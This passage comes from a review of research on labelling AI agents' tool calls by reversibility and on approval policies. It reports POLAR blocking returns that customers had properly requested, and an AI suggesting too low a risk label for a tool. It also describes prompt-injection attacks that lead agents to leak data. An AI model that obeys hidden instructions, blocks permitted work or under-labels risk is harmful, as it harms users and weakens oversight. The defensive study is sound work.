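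They also had a sample of 150 tools reviewed, with extra weight on the rarer classes. The reviewer rated 148 and left two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. The last two columns show the result:

| Class in the registry | Tools with hints | Same class from the hints | Tools rated by the reviewer | Same class from the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 303 | 280 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 28 | 7 | 31 | 1 |
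| R2 | 13 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 39 | 3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 98 | 73 | 34 | 30 |
| Total | 481 | 363 | 148 | 75 |

The hints and the registry give different classes for 118 tools, and the hints give the higher class for 85 of them. If an agent has to ask before using tools classed R2 or higher, 61 of these differences change whether it asks. An agent that follows the hints asks about 41 tools that don't require it under the registry's classes, and goes ahead without asking for 20 that do.

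Agreement is good at the two ends of the scale and poor in the middle. Across R1 to R3, the classes that separate exact undo, compensation and difficult recovery, the hints match the registry for 10 of 80 tools and the reviewer matches it for 17. Dividing the tools into only "reads", "irreversible" and "everything else" would have produced far fewer disagreements, but it would have left out most of what the scheme adds.

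The reviewer's overall match of 51% understates agreement across the whole registry, because the sample contains so many tools from the classes in the middle. Weighting each class by its actual size in the registry gives about 74%. Neither figure measures accuracy, because the only reviewer, Sufi, had helped write the scheme, and 139 of the 148 ratings were AI suggestions that Sufi approved in batches.

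The disagreements about R1 matter most in practice, because it is the highest class in which the agent may act first and report later. Of the 31 tools listed as R1 in the registry, the reviewer moved 30 to a higher class. The two sets of classifications were based on different assumptions about whether outsiders would see the change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to count possible failures. Two people who haven't agreed on the state boundary and the principal can give the same tool different classes without either making a mistake.

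### Replaying recorded attacks

To see what approval policies would do, Waghmare and Sufi applied several to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. About half the runs came from AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, and the rest came from τ²-bench, which simulates customer service. Attackers had succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of those.

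Their own policy, the session guard, combines the classes with a record of what the agent has already done. Once the agent has read any data, every call that could send data out becomes R4, unless the destination is on an approved list. They compared it with a rule that asks before every change and a rule that asks only before severe actions:

| Policy | Attack actions that need approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs | Successful harmless runs with no requests |
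|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 | 312 of 770 |
| Ask before every change | 18 of 29 | 1,895 | 118 of 770 |
| Session guard | 29 of 29 | 1,904 | 119 of 770 |

The guard caught 11 more attack actions than the rule about changes, with nine more requests. All 11 depended on treating a web visit as a possible way to send data out, since a web address can contain stolen text. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, the guard caught only 18 attack actions, the same number as the rule. The gain therefore came from tracking what the agent had read and where it could send it, so the replay is only weak evidence for reversibility labels.

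The small increase in requests is also an average that includes many runs where the guard made no difference. All 11 extra catches came from tasks in a simulated workplace chat. In the 21 harmless runs of those tasks, requests rose by 38%, from 34 to 47. A company whose agents work mostly in workplace chat can expect an increase closer to 38%.

Classifying calls by reversibility didn't reduce interruptions either. The guard would have requested confirmation for more than one in five calls in harmless runs. Saving copies of files, so that more edits counted as R1, would have removed only one of its 1,904 requests. Few of the recorded tasks involved private files, so saving copies might help more with an agent that mainly writes documents.

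### Blocking calls in customer service

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on live runs of τ²-bench. Six models handled simulated airline, retail and telecoms customers, with 150 attempts for each pairing of model and customer type. With POLAR, the average task reward, which measures how well the agent completed its tasks, rose in 8 of the 18 pairings.

The researchers also compared runs of the same task with and without POLAR. Counting a change as clear only if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero gives a more cautious picture:

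| Customers | Clear gain | Clear loss | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 3 models | 1 model | 2 models |
| Retail | none | 3 models | 3 models |
| Telecoms | 1 model | none | 5 models |

The gains were mostly among weaker models serving airline customers. With POLAR, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.29 to 0.47, while Qwen3.5 27B, the best model without it, fell from 0.66 to 0.54. A weak agent often makes the wrong change, so it can score better by making fewer changes. A stronger agent that makes fewer changes misses more of the ones it should have made.

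In retail, a correct label can lead to a bad decision. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods because they have effects outside the shop's system. But a customer who wants to return a pair of shoes has asked for that effect. The reward of Qwen3.5 27B in retail fell from 0.38 to 0.17. Kang and colleagues also built a version of POLAR that asks the user for consent, but they couldn't verify its results.

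It is also unclear how much the recovery rules contributed. In one test, the researchers kept only the rules in which another tool exactly reverses the action. The airline tasks have no such tools, so this version blocked almost every change. It raised the reward of the weak model they tried by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version, so on this evidence, working out whether a recovery existed was no better than blocking almost every change.

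### Revising a task halfway through

The experiment by Zhai and colleagues measured a different benefit, the work an agent can keep when the user changes the instructions. They compared five responses, using DeepSeek-V3 as the agent and a second copy of the model to judge quality:

| Response | Quality (1 to 5) | Wasted steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know the change from the start | 3.79 | 0 | 77,100 |
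| Roll back to the first conflict | 3.07 | 0.78 | 136,800 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.17 | 11.41 | 116,600 |
| Carry on with the new instructions | 2.78 | 0 | 137,000 |
| Ignore the change | 1.99 | 0 | 110,000 |

Wasting 14.6 times fewer steps didn't make the run cheaper, because rolling back used 17% more tokens than starting again.

The timing of the change also favoured rolling back. The user's new instructions arrived immediately after the agent's first compensable or irreversible action and always contradicted it. The agent therefore usually had only one step to undo, while starting again meant discarding eight or more earlier steps. In separate runs with a scripted stand-in for the model, some changes arrived only after all such actions were complete. Rolling back then wasted 2.1 steps and starting again wasted 7.7, less than four times as many.

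The benefit of rolling back also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, quality was 2.07 after rolling back, 2.48 after starting again and 2.08 when the agent ignored the change. A rollback helps only if the agent can then make a sensible new plan. The tools were simulated and already correctly labelled, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone could label real tools well enough for the method to work.

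### How many real calls are irreversible

The best figure for real use is still Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of its customers' tool calls appeared irreversible. Claude judged each call from its context, including the agent's instructions and the preceding conversation. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications against internal data where it could, but for privacy reasons its staff could not read the customers' calls.

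The 0.8% figure depends on how "irreversible" is defined. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which Zhai and colleagues would call compensable. The figure is also a share of calls, and one task can involve many calls. If each call in a 50-call task had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, about a third of such tasks would contain at least one irreversible call. The real share of tasks is probably lower, because irreversible calls tend to cluster in certain kinds of work, such as answering customers.

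The share of calls also differs greatly from the share of tools. In the registry, 21% of tools are R4. The gap is not surprising, because agents read and edit files far more often than they publish or pay, and the two figures come from different classifiers. But it undermines one of the formal results of Zhai and colleagues, which is that if a quarter of an agent's tools are compensable or irreversible, at least a quarter of its actions will, on average, have unavoidable costs. That is true only if the agent uses those tools at least as often as the others. For example, an agent with three tools for reading and one for publishing might publish in only one of every 100 calls.

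### The missing measurement

None of these studies measured how much harm the labels prevent. In the replay, nobody answered the approval requests, and a person who approves requests out of habit would have let the attacks through. Kang and colleagues have no record of which of POLAR's 1,745 blocked calls were harmful and which a customer had properly asked for. The studies also did not compare predicted recovery costs with actual costs or have several people label the same calls independently.

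A direct test would randomly assign real tasks to agents with and without the labels, then compare lasting damage, completed tasks and the time people spent on approvals. The test would have to be large because serious mistakes are rare. If one task in 1,000 causes lasting damage and the labels halve that rate, the test would need about 47,000 tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with busy agents could run such a test, but a small research group probably couldn't.

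### Labelling the tool or the call

A label on a tool is easy to manage because someone can check it once, before any agent uses the tool, and it doesn't depend on what the agent writes in the call. But the label has to cover the worst thing the tool can do. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), a proposal to extend the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a tool called "manage_files" that can both read and delete files. Its supplier has to mark it as destructive, so the client may ask for approval even when a call only reads files.

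Under the proposal, the client would send the tool's name and intended arguments to the server before making the call, and the server would return hints for that call. For "manage_files" with the action "read", it would return "read-only". The proposal became a formal draft in February 2026, and the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations is considering whether run-time hints belong in the protocol.

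The main objection is that a tool call's arguments are easy to misread. A database query that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can call a function that changes data. In Waghmare and Sufi's review, the AI proposed R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it missed an option that saves the results to a file. This kind of error is worse than an overcautious label because it removes a request for approval that was needed.

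Waghmare and Sufi start with the tool's worst case and lower the class only when a rule specifically recognises the form of the call. If an argument is missing or unfamiliar, the call keeps the higher class. They wrote 58 such rules for 40 tools, and the software gave the expected class in all 738 checks. But the expected classes came from the same rules, so the checks tested whether the software follows the rules, not whether the rules are right. SamMorrowDrums's proposal likewise keeps the tool's ordinary hints as the worst case. An untrusted server could still falsely label a single call "read-only", so a client should ignore a lower label from any server whose ordinary hints it doesn't trust.

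A tool call's arguments are sometimes not enough to classify it either. The request that deleted PocketOS's volume would have looked much the same if the volume had held only test data. To tell the cases apart, the client would have had to find out what used the volume and whether a separate backup existed. POLAR's check of the current database can help with this, but only if the database contains the relevant facts.

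The earlier calls in a session matter too. The Model Context Protocol blog points out that a tool for searching emails becomes dangerous when the agent can also read untrusted text and send data out, because an attacker's hidden instructions can then lead the agent to leak the emails. Deleting a backup also becomes more serious if the agent's next task is to clean up the live database. A practical system can give each tool a cautious label, relax it for recognised arguments, and tighten it again when the state of the system or the agent's earlier actions require it.

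### Treating unknown calls as irreversible

Both the R0–R4 classifier and the protocol's defaults treat an unlabelled tool as the worst case, because a wrong guess can permanently destroy data, while an unnecessary request only wastes somebody's time. At 50p a request, as in the earlier calculation, asking is worthwhile even if only one unknown call in 10,000 would cause a £10,000 loss.

However, most unfamiliar tools are probably harmless. If a new server resembled those in the registry, about 19 of every 30 tools would only read. Asking before each of these calls could lead to the automatic approvals that OpenAI warns about. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people with around 750 sessions. Approval requests can't protect people who have switched them off, though experienced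 users also interrupted the agent more often, so they may have changed how they supervise it rather than stopped.

At five minutes each, someone could label 30 unknown tools in two and a half hours, and after that the default for unknown tools would rarely apply. Until the tools are labeled, the client could run an unfamiliar one on a test copy of the system, or let the agent continue with other parts of the task while it waits for an answer. A company that won't spend two and a half hours labeling a server's tools probably shouldn't give its agents access to that server.

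Recording "unknown" separately from "irreversible" also helps, even if the agent has to ask in both cases. The person asked should check whether an irreversible action is right, but if the label is "unknown", they should first find out what the tool does. If both appear as R4, they may assume that someone has already checked what the tool does. Combining the two would also make R4 counts hard to interpret, because a rise could mean either riskier work or a new server without labels.

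The default should also cover unrecognised commands run through general-purpose tools, such as a command line. If a client blocks an unfamiliar deletion tool but allows any command, the agent can still delete the same files with a command.

### A few classes or an estimate of cost

Classes are quick to assign and easy to turn into rules. A developer can require an agent to ask before any R3 action without knowing, for example, the price of a hotel room. But classes don't show the size of the loss. Losing a £1 fee and losing a £1,000 fee can both be R2, so counting the calls in a class doesn't give their total loss. The registry review also suggests that the middle classes are hard to apply consistently.

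With a cost estimate for each action, the client can keep a running total of the money at risk. If an agent refunds £80 to each of four customers, up to £320 is at risk, since the customers might not repay mistaken refunds. A limit of £200 would stop the agent before the third refund. An estimate can also settle some arguments about classes. For example, it hardly matters whether a leftover internal table makes an action R1 or R2 if everyone agrees that the table costs nothing.

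One objection to numerical estimates is that they often look more precise than they are. POLAR's scale runs from 0 to 1, but the 979 recoveries it approved in one set of runs had only four different scores: 1, 0.99, 0.855 and 0.81. Counting zero, the scale worked much like a scheme with five classes. Small changes to the threshold can therefore have large effects. In a separate set of airline runs, raising it from 0.80 to 0.85 would have cut the share of decisions with an acceptable recovery from 37% to 18%.

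A rough range would avoid most of this false precision. A curator may not know whether cancelling a booking will cost £28 or £35, but can usually tell that it will cost between £10 and £100. The client can add up the upper limits of the ranges and compare the total with a spending limit. A range is better than a score between 0 and 1 because people can check it against real bills and correct it.

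Disclosure and the loss of unique data still need a class of their own. Any cost assigned to a leaked medical record would be largely arbitrary, and an agent with a large enough budget would be allowed to leak one. It seems best to use a separate class for effects that nobody can take back and a cost range for everything else.

It must be possible to prove a reversibility label wrong, whatever form the label takes. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that each entry name the affected state, the saved information, the recovery action, the principal's authority to carry it out, and the conditions under which it works. Their registry listed committing to Git as R1 without conditions, but in their trials the listed undo failed during a merge. A corrected entry would be "R1, unless a merge is in progress", which a developer can test in a few minutes.
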